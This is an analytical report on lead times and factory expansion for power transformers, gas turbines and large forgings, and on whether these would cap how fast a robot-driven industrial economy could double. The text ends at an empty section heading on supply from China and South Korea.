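# Lead times for transformers, gas turbines and large forgings, and how fast industry could double

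## Why heavy machines might limit how fast industry can double

Power plants, grids and big factories depend on large power transformers, heavy-duty gas turbines and large forgings. Few firms make this equipment, each unit takes months of work, and since 2021 buyers have waited years for delivery. If AI and robots could do all the work that people now do in factories, in mines and on building sites, physical output might grow many times faster than it does today. Power plants and grid connections would then have to grow just as fast, but the firms that supply their heaviest parts plan their expansions over years. In this report, the floor claim is the argument that this equipment sets a minimum doubling time for industry, even with unlimited robot labour.

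### The equipment

A power transformer raises or lowers the voltage of an alternating current. Raising the voltage cuts losses because a line can then carry the same power with less current, and the heat it wastes rises with the square of the current. A generator step-up transformer raises a big generator's output to the grid's voltage, often hundreds of thousands of volts. Other transformers lower the voltage in stages for towns and factories. A large power transformer, usually one of 100 megavolt-amperes or more (enough to carry roughly 100 megawatts), consists of copper windings around a steel core in a tank of oil. It can weigh several hundred tonnes, and its maker designs it for one particular site. Each customer needs only a few. Saville (2026), in *Counting Atoms*, a series of essays on the physical limits of the AI build-out, counts two to four for a data-centre campus that draws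 100 megawatts, plus 20 to 50 smaller medium-voltage transformers.

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas drives rows of blades on a shaft that turns a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are large stationary machines for power plants, while the smaller aeroderivative turbines are based on aircraft engines. The biggest heavy-duty models weigh several hundred tonnes and deliver more than 500 megawatts each, so two of them match a typical nuclear reactor. Wind, solar and hydroelectric plants don't need gas turbines, but a country that has gas and wants a lot of new power available at any hour generally builds them.

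Forging means pressing hot solid metal into shape, whereas casting means pouring liquid metal into a mould. They are different capabilities, though people often lump them together, as the head of the US Forging Industry Association told reporters (Cushman, *Forging industry has needed capacity, FIA argues*). Most forgings are modest in size, and a heavy tank contains around 550 of them. The argument that heavy machines limit how fast industry can double is about the largest forgings: the shafts of the biggest turbines and generators, the pressure vessels of nuclear reactors, and the heavy rolls that flatten steel in a mill. The largest of these start as steel ingots of several hundred tonnes, and few presses anywhere can work a piece of that size.

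A gas-fired power station needs transformers, gas turbines and large forgings. Forged parts spin inside the turbine and the generator, and the electricity cannot reach the grid without a step-up transformer, so one missing item can leave the rest idle. The lead time for transformers, from placing an order to receiving it, rose from around 50 weeks in 2021 to an average of 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in ChinaTalk's *Gridlocked*. By March 2026, gas turbine makers had enough orders to keep them busy until 2029, according to Saville.

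### Doubling time, and why workers limit it

The industrial doubling time is how long an economy takes to double its physical output, including its machines and factories. Physical output is measured in tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and numbers of machines, whatever their price. If output grows continuously at a rate g per year, the doubling time in years is 0.69 divided by g. At 3 percent a year, output doubles every 23 years. Doubling every year takes a continuous growth rate of 69 percent a year.

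Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that industry grows slowly today because the supply of workers is limited. A country that builds more factories cannot also manufacture the people to staff them, and a second lathe is no use to a workshop with one machinist. So people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the remainder replaces worn-out equipment.

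If robots can do workers' jobs, labour becomes something factories can make. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so it earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The workforce can then grow along with the factories, and it makes sense to put far more of each year's output into new capacity.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe factories whose machines make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group. They and Binder both estimate that such an economy could double in about a year, whereas today's takes decades.

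A collection of factories that reproduces itself has to reproduce every kind of machine it needs. If the number of robots doubles every few months but the number of transformers does not, then once the grid's spare capacity is used up, the robots can put up new buildings but cannot power them.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for robot parts that could limit production. They found one in reducers, the precision gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current world output of reducers would cap production at about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, some 30 times what makers built in 2025. But they judged that reducer output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Reducers are small and standardised, and makers already produce them by the million. Output of 300-tonne transformers, each designed for one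 substation, is harder to increase, which makes it appealing to claim that heavy machines set a floor on how fast industry can double.

### The claim in four premises

1. A growing industrial base needs large transformers, gas turbines and large forgings in proportion to its size.
2. The makers of this equipment cannot expand in less than several years.
3. Robot labour does not change that.
4. So industry cannot double faster than this equipment can.

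This version of the argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published all of it. Epoch AI, the research institute where Denain and Rivière did their study, has observed that people think about bottlenecks to the real-world effects of very capable AI, but mostly don't work out how long a given technology would take or what resources it would need. Some published writers hold one or two of the premises, often for reasons that have nothing to do with robots.

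The claim that industry needs heavy equipment in proportion to its size has the widest support. In pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026), Bruno Melles, who manages Hitachi Energy's transformer business, attributes the present rush of orders to the electrification of industry and transport, renewable power and AI data centres. A Fortune article (2026) linked to the same company goes further and calls the AI transformation impossible without new grid infrastructure. Hitachi Energy has a commercial interest in this view, but the physics supports it as long as factories draw their power from a grid.

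Transformers typically last about 40 years, according to ChinaTalk, so in a grid that does not grow, makers replace about one fortieth of the stock each year. If the economy doubled in a year and the stock of transformers grew in proportion, makers would have to add as many transformers as already exist, roughly 40 times the replacement rate. Real grids do grow, so the true multiple is smaller, though probably still above ten. This calculation assumes that each unit of industry will need as much transformer capacity as it does today. A cheaper way of delivering power, or one that did not need the largest units, would weaken that assumption.

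Makers currently expand slowly, but there is disagreement about why. For gas turbines, Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) cites exotic materials, sophisticated processes, the large investment that any increase requires, and suppliers scattered around the world who are themselves short of people and facilities. Plentiful robots would relieve the shortage of people, and might relieve the shortage of facilities if they can build them. It is less clear how much they would help with the sophisticated processes.

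Saville comes closest to asserting a floor outright. He is an engineer who runs CloudNC, which sells machining software, so he has a commercial interest in drawing attention to a lack of machinists. He imagines a Manhattan Project for each bottleneck in the AI build-out, with 125,000 workers, unlimited political priority and no regulatory friction. Even then, he estimates "a floor of 3-5 years for most bottlenecks", with three to four years for transformers and four to five for gas turbines.

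Some of the delay in Saville's account comes from people, because there is no workforce of trained coil winders and a machinist needs years of practice to hold a tolerance. Robots with the skill already in their software would remove that part. The rest comes from materials. The magnetic steel in a transformer's core has to be annealed, a slow heat treatment whose chemistry he calls irreducible. A turbine blade is a single crystal of nickel alloy that takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify, and a new foundry takes two to three years to get its rejection rate down.

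These are weaker grounds for a minimum doubling time than they seem. A 72-hour cycle limits one furnace to about 120 cycles a year but does not limit the number of furnaces. The rejection rate is a better argument, because it depends on what the foundry has learned, and nobody knows how much faster AI would learn it. Saville does not address this. His mobilisation uses human workers throughout, so it supports the premise that makers need years to expand but does not address the premise about robot labour.

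Elon Musk does discuss robots, and he treats the turbine shortage as something to get around. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in February 2026, he said that people from the software world were about to have "a hard lesson in hardware", and that the limiting factor for gas turbines was their blades and vanes (the fixed counterparts of the blades), which only three casting companies in the world make. A buyer can get everything else in the turbine 12 to 18 months sooner. He said SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make the blades and vanes themselves. When one of his hosts objected that building a million humanoid robots takes the very manufacturing base that the robots are supposed to supply, he answered that "you can close that recursive loop pretty quickly". Musk sells robots or plans to, and he gave no timetable, but he has had to hunt for turbines himself. An essay in Nautilus rejects the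 idea of a fast robot economy and expects the robot revolution to take "decades at best", but its scepticism is general and isn't based on heavy equipment.

Total output can double in less time than the lead time for a machine, so a lead time is not necessarily a floor on the doubling time. A lead time measures how long one buyer waits for one machine, while a doubling time measures how quickly the total grows. For example, an apprenticeship may last four years while the number of apprentices doubles every year, provided that enough of them start. Saville's figure of three to five years is for a single push to relieve a shortage, starting from today's factories. Binder also expects a slow start, with several years before overall output first doubles, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that would make more. Denain and Rivière likewise treat the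 time it takes to build a new robot factory, six to nine months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, as a delay at the beginning.

Heavy machines set a floor on industry's doubling time only if the output of transformers, turbines and forgings takes several years to double every time, including after robots have built most of the plants that make them. A slow first doubling is not enough. If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes a year, industry grows 32-fold in eight years, compared with twenty years if every doubling takes four.

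## What a quoted lead time measures

People often cite lead times as evidence that manufacturers expand slowly. For example, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that analysts at the consulting firm PwC put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. That figure measures how long a buyer waits for delivery, not how long the industry needs to start making more transformers.

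### Queue time, build time and expansion time

A lead time is the sum of queue time and build time. Queue time is how long an order waits for a production slot while the factory works through earlier orders. Build time is how long the maker takes to produce the unit once production begins, including any wait for parts ordered for it. The floor claim depends on expansion time, which is not part of a lead time. Expansion time runs from a maker's decision to add factory capacity to the first output from that capacity. A three-year lead time reflects the order book of the maker's existing factory, and its next factory might take one year to build or six.

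Edmonds runs the North American transformer supply chain at Hitachi Energy. In *I help manage one of the world's most constrained supply chains* (2026), he describes a persistent delay long before a transformer enters production, while staff work through thousands of pages of technical and legal requirements. Some of that work comes before the order, so the lead time doesn't include it. The rest can be done while the order waits in the queue, so it doesn't delay delivery when the queue is long. In *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, written in 2024 for the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, Schwartz describes buyers who commit to purchases years ahead with little more than a voltage and a power rating, then settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. For most of that wait, the specification is unfinished and nobody is working on the machine.

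### Little's law

Little's law takes its name from the operations researcher John Little, who proved it in 1961. For a factory it reads:

average wait = backlog ÷ yearly output

It holds for any queue in a steady state, whatever happens inside the factory. The backlog includes both units on the shop floor and orders not yet started, so the wait is the whole lead time.

Suppose a factory delivers 100 units a year, takes three months to build each one, and holds 100 orders. A new buyer waits one year. Of the 100 orders, 25 are in production and 75 are in the queue. If orders then run at 200 a year for two years while the factory still delivers 100 a year, the backlog grows by 100 a year to 300, and a new buyer waits three years. The factory still has 25 units in production and each still takes three months, so the two extra years are all queue time.

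If orders then return to 100 a year, the backlog stays at 300 and the factory keeps quoting three years indefinitely, even though it is keeping up with demand. Orders would have to run at 50 a year for four years to bring the wait back to one year. Doubling output would immediately cut the wait to 18 months.

As with the four-year apprenticeships, a long lead time is compatible with fast growth. If a maker's output grows by 50 percent a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. A maker growing at that rate might deliver 100 units this year, 150 next year and 225 the year after. If it already holds 475 orders, a buyer who orders today gets a machine in three years. As long as orders also grow by 50 percent a year, the quote stays at three years, even after ten years, when the maker delivers 58 times as many units. Dividing the 475 orders by this year's output would give 4.75 years, which is too long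 because Little's law assumes steady output. Delays do limit growth when a factory needs the delayed machines to make more of the same machines, but that requires a separate calculation.

Lead times can also be short while the industry is shrinking. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, describes a period of weak demand when buyers could get a transformer within months. Makers were cutting capacity at the time. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at BloombergNEF, told pv magazine that factories for grid equipment were underused and that some closed.

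### The plant at South Boston

Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, makes medium-size transformers at a plant in South Boston, Virginia. The local news site Potomac Local, citing a report by Cardinal News, gives the lead time there as about 80 weeks in 2026, up from 12 to 16 weeks. Chuck Perrine, who runs the company's power transformer operations in North America, said he had seen nothing like it in more than 30 years in the industry.

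Hitachi Energy does not seem to publish how long a unit spends in production at the plant. Hitachi Energy (2022) said a $37 million expansion there was partly meant to reduce factory cycle times, so if anything the build time should have fallen since. If buyers once received a transformer 12 to 16 weeks after ordering it, then building it, parts included, cannot have taken longer than that. Unless production has slowed, at least 64 of today's 80 weeks are queue time.

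Production may have slowed somewhat. Edmonds attributes longer lead times partly to reduced access to essential materials, and if a plant has to wait months for core steel, its build time increases. But the steel order spends most of that wait in the mill's queue.

Meanwhile the plant has grown. Virginia Business' *Hitachi Energy powers up $457M expansion in South Boston* (2026) gives about 450 employees in October 2022 and about 670 by March 2026. The clean-energy news site Electrek gives about 850 for the campus in mid-2026, though that may include people hired for a new factory next door. Employment is only a rough guide to output. But if output rose by half, as employment did up to March, while the wait grew at least fivefold, Little's law implies that the backlog is now seven to ten times what it was. Hiring at that pace would double the workforce in about six years, which is slow, but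 the plant was expanding throughout, and you couldn't tell that from its lead time.

The new factory provides a separate figure for how long expansion takes. Behr (2025), in *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*, reported the announcement in September 2025 and a planned start in the second half of 2028, about three years later. The company broke ground in June 2026. According to WSLS's *Hitachi breaks ground on $457 million facility, 825 new jobs created* (2026), construction should take around three years, which would mean mid-2029 if counted from the groundbreaking. The new factory will make larger transformers than the existing plant next door, so it won't directly shorten the 80-week queue. It would presumably have taken about as long to build when the existing plant was delivering in 12 weeks.

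Hitachi Energy expects a similar interval in Mississippi. T&D World's *Hitachi Energy Selects Mississippi for $528M Transformer Factory* gives late 2026 for the start of construction and 2029 for first production. The plant will more than double the company's transformer capacity in the state. The growth rate depends on both the size of an expansion and how long it takes.

Lead times indirectly affect how long expansion takes, because a new factory needs machinery that other companies make. Bruno Melles of Hitachi Energy told pv magazine that factory equipment can take two to four years to procure, especially the high-end systems for large power transformers. Part of that time is probably spent waiting in the equipment makers' order queues.

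Makers also choose to wait before they expand. Schierenbeck told S&P Global that Hitachi Energy invests only where "the capacity output actually is secured by backlog" or by long-term agreements with customers. *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026) gives the example of a $700 million deal with the German utility E.ON, and quotes Schierenbeck as saying that "nobody wants to overinvest". A maker with that policy will quote long lead times for as long as it is growing.

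### Reservations and duplicate orders

Some buyers now pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site for the project, pv magazine reported, citing Michael Novev of the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell. Gas turbine makers also sell production slots. A reservation delays later buyers even if the buyer who holds it never builds anything.

Ordering earlier can create a queue without any increase in need. Suppose the factory that delivers 100 transformers a year has customers who always need exactly 100 a year and have been ordering one year ahead. They start to worry about delays and, over two years, switch to ordering three years ahead. In those two years they order four years' worth of transformers, which is 400, or 200 a year. As in the earlier example, this surge produces a backlog of 300 and a lead time of three years. Yet customers install no more transformers than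 before, and each one arrives when its buyer wants it. The new lead time then persists, because a customer who orders later than the others gets a transformer too late.

Duplicate orders distort the figures further. A buyer who needs one transformer places orders with several makers, takes the first to arrive and cancels the rest. If half of a 300-order backlog consisted of duplicates, the true wait would be 18 months. A maker can't easily spot them, since the matching orders are with competitors. Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske report in *Mind the gap*, a 2025 Wood Mackenzie analysis, that US developers and utilities have to secure slots further and further ahead, and that delays and cancellations follow. This is weak evidence of duplicate ordering, because buyers also cancel for other reasons, such as a solar farm losing its financing. Nobody outside the industry knows what share of transformer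 orders are duplicates. The share is probably lower where makers charge for slots, because holding a spare one costs money.

There is better evidence that stockpiling affects lead times. Schwartz reports that utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units that each serve a few houses, through 2022 and 2023. They then ordered fewer, and lead times for those units shortened, while lead times for pad-mounted transformers, which sit on the ground, rose to about 75 weeks.

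In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, some brokers go much further and suggest there is no real shortage. In their view, factories have enough capacity and the bottleneck is how buyers purchase equipment.

### Prices and margins

Prices help test the brokers' view. If buyers were merely ordering early and nobody was short of a transformer, makers would find it hard to charge much more. Unit prices for power transformers have risen 77 percent since 2019, according to Power Magazine. Higher costs alone could explain that rise, so margins are better evidence. Schwartz reports that between 2020 and 2024 makers' margins grew fourfold on power transformers and nearly fivefold on distribution transformers, until they made up about 20 percent of what a unit costs. Prices stayed high even after steel and copper prices had stabilised.

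Schwartz puts the price rise since 2020 at 70 to 75 percent or more. At that rate, a transformer that sold for $100 in 2020 would have sold for about $172 in 2024, of which $34 was margin. If the margin quadrupled over that period, it was about $9 in 2020. Higher margins would then account for roughly $25 of the $72 increase, a little over a third, and higher costs would account for the rest.

The brokers are probably wrong that there is no shortage, because buyers who could easily get a transformer elsewhere would not pay that premium. Panic might explain part of it, but buyers have kept paying it for years. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers in the US fell 30 percent short of demand in 2025, according to Power Magazine.

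However, margins show only that capacity is scarce now, not how quickly makers could add more. High margins normally attract new factories. When margins stay high for years, either factories take years to build or makers hold back because they expect demand to slump. Both seem to be true of transformers. Schwartz points to the high capital cost of entering the market, and Gonzalez Isla says makers are cautious because they see the boom as "another quick wave". Makers would have less reason for caution if the economy kept doubling, because a new factory would soon have customers.

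### What would remain if orders fell

A quoted lead time for a transformer, turbine or forging can be divided into queue time and build time. Queue time is the part that would disappear if orders fell below output for long enough to clear the backlog. At South Boston, about 64 to 68 of the 80 weeks are queue time, and the remaining 12 to 16 are build time.

The lead time from before the boom is usually the best estimate of the wait that would remain. Power Magazine, using Wood Mackenzie data, gives a pre-pandemic range of 30 to 60 weeks for transformers in general. Boucher and colleagues put the average for power transformers at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. By these figures, between half and three-quarters of the wait would disappear, although the older range may cover a different mix of sizes.

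The 128-week average was 10 weeks lower than a quarter earlier. Factories are unlikely to have shortened production by 10 weeks in three months, so most of the drop must have come from a shorter queue. Boucher and colleagues expect the US shortage of generator step-up transformers to shrink from over 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030, partly because declining support for renewable power will reduce orders.

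Some of the remaining weeks may be queue time further up the supply chain. If a transformer factory waits a month for core steel, that month counts towards its build time. The wait would remain if only that factory's orders fell, but most of it would probably disappear if orders for core steel fell everywhere.

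## Power transformers

Late core steel delays a transformer, and the factory still has months of work to do after the steel arrives. Some of that work needs skilled people, and some takes as long as the physical processes require. The times given here are rough figures for a unit of a few hundred megavolt-amperes and vary between makers.

### How makers build a large transformer

Design usually takes two to four months. The buyer sets the voltages, the power rating and the energy losses it will accept, and the route to the site limits the size and weight. Engineers then design a core and windings that meet these requirements and can survive a short circuit, when magnetic forces of hundreds of tonnes can act on the coils. The buyer reviews the drawings. Nearly all of the work at this stage is engineering labor. Once the design is firm, the maker orders steel, copper and other parts, which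 can take longer to arrive than any step in the factory takes to complete.

The core carries the magnetic field from one winding to the other. It consists of steel sheets about a quarter of a millimetre thick, each with an insulating coating, because currents would circulate in a solid block and waste energy as heat. A machine cuts the sheets with slanted ends, and a crew lays them a few at a time with overlapping joints. If each sheet weighs 5 kilograms, a 100-tonne core contains 20,000 of them. Cutting and stacking take one to two weeks, and some makers have begun to automate the stacking.

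Winding needs the most skill. A winder guides paper-wrapped copper onto a slowly turning cylinder, keeps the tension even, and inserts spacers that leave channels for oil. A nicked strand can make the transformer fail years later. Winding one large coil takes one to three weeks. A three-phase unit has at least six coils, but a plant can wind them side by side if it has enough machines and winders. New transformer workers take six to eight months to become fully productive, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by NIAC, the council of executives that advises the US president on infrastructure.

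Next, a crane lowers the coils over the upright legs of the core. A crew closes the top of the core sheet by sheet, connects the coils and fits the tap changer, a switch that adjusts the voltage by changing how many turns of a coil are in use. This takes two to four weeks and is mostly skilled manual work.

The assembly then goes into a vacuum oven to dry. Paper and pressboard (a dense board made from wood pulp) absorb water from the air, often 6 percent of their weight or more, and water weakens the insulation. The maker has to bring the moisture below about half a percent, but can heat the oven only a little above 100 degrees Celsius because more heat would damage the paper. Water leaves thick board by diffusion, which takes four times as long if the board is twice as thick. A large unit spends roughly three days to a week in the oven, and adding workers does not shorten that time.

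A crew then has to put the dry assembly in its tank within hours, before it absorbs moisture again. The crew keeps the tank under vacuum for a day or two, then fills it with oil. The unit stands for several more days while the oil soaks into the insulation and the last bubbles dissolve.

Testing takes about a week if all goes well. Engineers run the transformer until its temperature settles, which can take a day. They also apply voltage pulses that imitate lightning, at more than a million volts for a 500-kilovolt unit, and measure partial discharges, tiny sparks that reveal flaws in the insulation. If a unit fails, a crew has to open it, repair it and dry it again, which can take weeks or months. The test bay must be big enough to keep those voltages away from the walls, and a plant may have only one.

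Workers drain the oil and take off the outer parts to make the transformer light enough to move. The largest units travel by barge or on railcars with many axles. Virginia Transformer, a US maker, plans a dedicated rail spur at its next factory, according to Plant Services' *Virginia Transformer to build new Alabama transformer plant, hire 1,100*. Transport takes a few weeks within a continent and two or three months from overseas, and reassembly on site takes a few more weeks.

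Because some of these steps overlap, a large unit occupies the factory for perhaps three to five months. Designing it and getting parts bring the total to around a year if suppliers deliver promptly. Patrick Tarver, one of the brokers who deny there is a shortage, told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approved the drawings. That is less than half the average US wait in mid-2025. He sells transformers, and the magazine noted that his claim is hard to check, but it is consistent with the time the work takes.

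Ovens and test bays limit how many units a plant can finish. Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, will eventually make 57 large transformers a year, according to the National Law Review. That is one every six and a half days, about as fast as a single oven or test bay could handle them. A plant at this limit needs another oven or bay before more workers can raise its output.

Many plants are not running at full capacity. Banovic (2026), in the Transformer Magazine column *Supply chains under pressure*, cites 2024 industry research in which 45 percent of respondents had idle capacity because they lacked workers. By contrast, *Material and equipment unavailability*, from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America, describes factories as already running at their limits. Both can be true if some plants lack workers and others lack equipment. Banovic's figure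 is stronger evidence because it comes from the industry itself, though it is two years old.

### Waits by size class

Lead times for small transformers rose faster than those for large ones and have since fallen further. Distribution transformers, which serve streets and individual buildings, took three months to arrive in 2018 and more than two years by January 2024, according to APPA (2024), the association of publicly owned US utilities. MRO reports that large substation transformers took one to two years before 2020 and more than five in 2024.

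The MRO figure for 2024 is probably the top of the range. NIAC cites Wood Mackenzie's range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units and mentions one US factory that quoted five years. The International Energy Agency surveyed the industry in 2024 for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). T&D World's *IEA Report* says large power transformers took up to four years to procure, and EUCI, a training company for the power industry, says that was twice as long as in 2021.

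Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), a study of the US market, gives the best averages and draws on the same survey as the 128-week average for power transformers. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the wait for generator step-up units fell from 148 to 143 weeks (other accounts of the same survey give 144), a smaller drop than for power transformers. The wait for three-phase pad-mounted transformers, which supply shops, factories and data centres, rose from 30 to 46 weeks over the same period. The survey sorts transformers by type but not size, so the 128-week average may combine waits for a 20-megavolt-ampere unit and one 20 times as powerful.

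| Class | Before the shortage | 2024 | Mid-2025 average | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 1–2 years (substation units) | 80–210 weeks | 128 weeks (all sizes) | up to 3–4 years |
| Generator step-up units | – | 80–210 weeks | 143 weeks | up to 3–4 years |
| Three-phase pad-mounted | 3 months (all distribution units) | over 2 years (all distribution units) | 46 weeks | 40–65 weeks (one contractor) |
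| Single-phase pad-mounted | 3 months (all distribution units) | over 2 years (all distribution units) | 24 weeks | – |

The 2026 figures for large units are upper limits. In May, pv magazine reported PwC's figure of four years. In July, the lender CoBank found that lead times for some grid equipment had been three or four years, according to the National Law Review. These figures are not evidence that waits have grown since mid-2025, because buyers were already reporting waits of up to four years in 2024. The longest waits seem to have stayed about the same for two years, and it is unclear whether the average has kept falling.

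Lead times have shortened the most for single-phase distribution units. Those for three-phase pad-mounted units shortened and then lengthened again. Terrapin Construction Group, the contractor in the table, based its range on its own orders. That is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests that waits for the three-phase units had not shortened again by 2026.

Wood Mackenzie expects this split to continue. It estimates that the US was short about 44,000 pole-mounted transformers in 2025 but will have a surplus by 2030, while the shortage of three-phase pad-mounted units will grow from about 28,000 to 44,000. It expects the shortage of power transformers to shrink from about 7,400 units to 1,100 as new factories open and orders from renewable power projects fall.

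Wood Mackenzie estimates that demand for generator step-up units in 2025 was double the available supply. That figure takes the order backlog into account, so early ordering inflates it, and the true shortage was probably smaller.

Demand for step-up transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and solar power explains much of the growth. NIAC compares a 1,000-megawatt thermal plant that averages 90 percent of its full output over a year with solar farms that average 18 percent. To produce the same energy, the solar farms need 5,000 megawatts of capacity, and so about five times as much transformer capacity. This complicates the first premise of the floor claim, because the step-up capacity that industry needs varies about fivefold with the source of electricity. An economy that built solar farms to avoid gas turbines would need more step-up capacity, unless it used the power on site.

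Prices have risen about 75 percent in real terms since 2019, according to an IEA figure reported by T&D World, and BloombergNEF puts the US increase at 79 percent, according to pv magazine. Wood Mackenzie's index for power transformers rose only 15 percent between January 2023 and 2025, so if the series are comparable, most of the increase came before 2023. The slowdown is consistent with a shortage that has stopped getting worse.

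### Steel, insulation and copper

Iron magnetises most easily along one direction of its crystals. In ordinary steel, the crystals point in different directions. To make grain-oriented steel, a mill adds about 3 percent silicon, then rolls and heats the metal so that nearly all the crystals line up along the sheet. In the final anneal, the step Saville called irreducible, coils sit in hydrogen at about 1,200 degrees Celsius. This takes about a week, including heating and cooling.

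Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of the steel used in transformer cores, according to the National Law Review, so US transformer makers depend on that company and on imports. Since the US taxed foreign steel in 2018, Wood Mackenzie reports, imports of this steel have fallen sharply, and makers have bought finished cores from Mexico and Canada to avoid the duty. The firm estimates that a 20-megavolt-ampere unit built in the US is priced at $1.36 million with an imported core and $1.41 million with imported steel, compared with $1.28 million before tariffs. This steel accounts for less than half of a transformer's cost, so steel tariffs alone cannot explain price rises of more than 70 percent.

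Banovic reports that the industry ranks core steel as its greatest materials risk, and that major suppliers such as Thyssenkrupp have cut production because of rising costs. Mills that cut output have spare capacity, so at least some of the shortage comes from energy costs and prices rather than from the time it takes to build a mill.

Regulation added to the uncertainty for makers of small transformers. NIAC describes a proposed US efficiency standard that would have favoured amorphous steel, which has no crystal structure and wastes less energy, but has no US source. In April 2024, the Department of Energy softened the rule and gave makers five years to adjust. About a quarter of new distribution transformers would still use amorphous steel. Makers of large units continue to use grain-oriented steel.

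Pressboard separates the windings and holds open the channels through which oil cools them. North American makers have traditionally bought their insulation from Europe, according to T&D World's *Powering the Grid*. Helmut Bockshammer, who manages insulation products at Hitachi Energy, calls it "one of the most critical bottlenecks in transformer manufacturing". His company is building a pressboard factory, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but the investment also suggests that he believes what he says.

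Other scarce parts include bushings, the insulated terminals that carry a high-voltage conductor through the steel wall of the tank. The maker has to dry and impregnate a bushing's many layers of paper and foil and test it at high voltage, much as with the transformer itself. For copper, Wood Mackenzie identifies the finished winding wire as the bottleneck, because few plants make it to the specifications that transformers require. In large units, each conductor is often a bundle of thin enamelled strands that swap places along its length so that they share the current evenly. Mining more copper would therefore not help much.

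These plants are smaller than steel mills, and makers can build some of them faster than a transformer factory. But they have to expand together, because doubling transformer output takes twice as much steel, pressboard and wire, and twice as many bushings and tap changers. A shortage of any one of these would hold up transformer production.

Factory machinery raises a similar problem, since Melles estimates that it takes two to four years to procure. For large power transformers, it includes drying ovens, steel-cutting lines, winding machines, impulse generators for the test bay, and cranes that can lift several hundred tonnes. When a factory opens three years after its announcement, its owner must have ordered the slowest items before the announcement, reserved places in line, or received them in less than four years.

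### How long new factories take

The dates of recent projects give a direct measure of expansion time. This table counts from each announcement to the first planned production.

| Project | Product | Announced | Planned production | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | by May 2024 | early 2027 | over 2½ years |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | September 2025 | second half of 2028 | about 3 years |
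| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | Medium power transformers | September 2026 | 2029 | 2¼ to 3¼ years |
| Eaton, Jonesville, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | February 2025 | 2027 | 2 to 3 years |
| ERMCO, Maricopa County, Arizona | Distribution transformers | early 2026 | fully operational by 2027 | 1 to 2 years |
| Hitachi Energy, London, Ontario | Pressboard and laminates | October 2026 | completion by 2028 | 1¼ to 2¼ years |

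Makers expect plants for large transformers to take about three years to build. Plants for small transformers and for components seem to take less, although Eaton expects to need two to three years even to convert an existing site. These estimates leave out the time before the announcement, when a company has to choose a site, compare subsidies and settle on a design, and the time after opening, when production is still below full capacity. Kurt Steinert of Hitachi Energy told Manufacturing Dive that the South Boston plant would not be at full production right away but would "ramp up fairly quickly".

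Steinert expected construction at South Boston to begin before the end of 2025, but the groundbreaking was in June 2026, about six months late. In September 2026, T&D World still gave 2028 as the start of operations, so Hitachi Energy may expect to make up the time, or work on the site may have begun before the ceremony.

The plant at Gallman will add less capacity than its size suggests. T&D World reports that operations will move there from Crystal Springs, less than seven miles away, so the planned doubling of capacity in Mississippi will add only a little more than the Crystal Springs plant's current capacity. The new plant will make medium-size units, and *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) gives their range as 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes at up to 230 kilovolts. In a Reuters report, *Hitachi Energy va investir 528 millions de dollars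 dans une nouvelle usine*, Kearney and Kaneko compare these units to a detached garage and the largest grid transformers to a two-storey house, and report that the plant could make dozens a year. Gallman will therefore do little for buyers waiting four years for the largest transformers.

Extending an existing factory looks cheaper than building a new one, and sometimes adds a larger share of capacity. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million in Georgia to raise output by 70 percent, and Hitachi Energy is spending C$270 million to nearly triple its production of large power transformers at Varennes, Quebec, according to Power Magazine. ERMCO, which makes distribution transformers, added 25,000 square feet and three production lines to its factory in Granby, Quebec. T&D World reports that this will let it double output to 200 units a month. An existing plant has trained staff, a rail connection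 and customers who have approved its products. A maker can extend one site only so many times, but it can copy a design that works. Virginia Transformer is basing its Alabama plant, for units of 2 to 500 megavolt-amperes, on its factory in Georgia, according to Plant Services.

Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. The $150 million Charlotte project will make 57 units a year at full capacity. If a large transformer sells for $5 million, a year's output would be worth $285 million, nearly twice what the project costs. Makers worldwide invested $7 billion in new projects in 2023 and 2024, with at least 50 new plants and expansions, according to the web page for Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*.

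The National Law Review argues that this investment "just can't outrun physics", because a new plant takes years to build, staff and qualify, however much its owner spends at the start. That comes close to the floor claim, but physics has little to do with putting up a building or training a workforce, which are jobs for people. Qualification does depend partly on fixed processes, since a new plant has to build, dry and test its first units before utilities will trust it. With a build time of a few months, that would account for perhaps a year out of three.

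### Supply from China and South Korea

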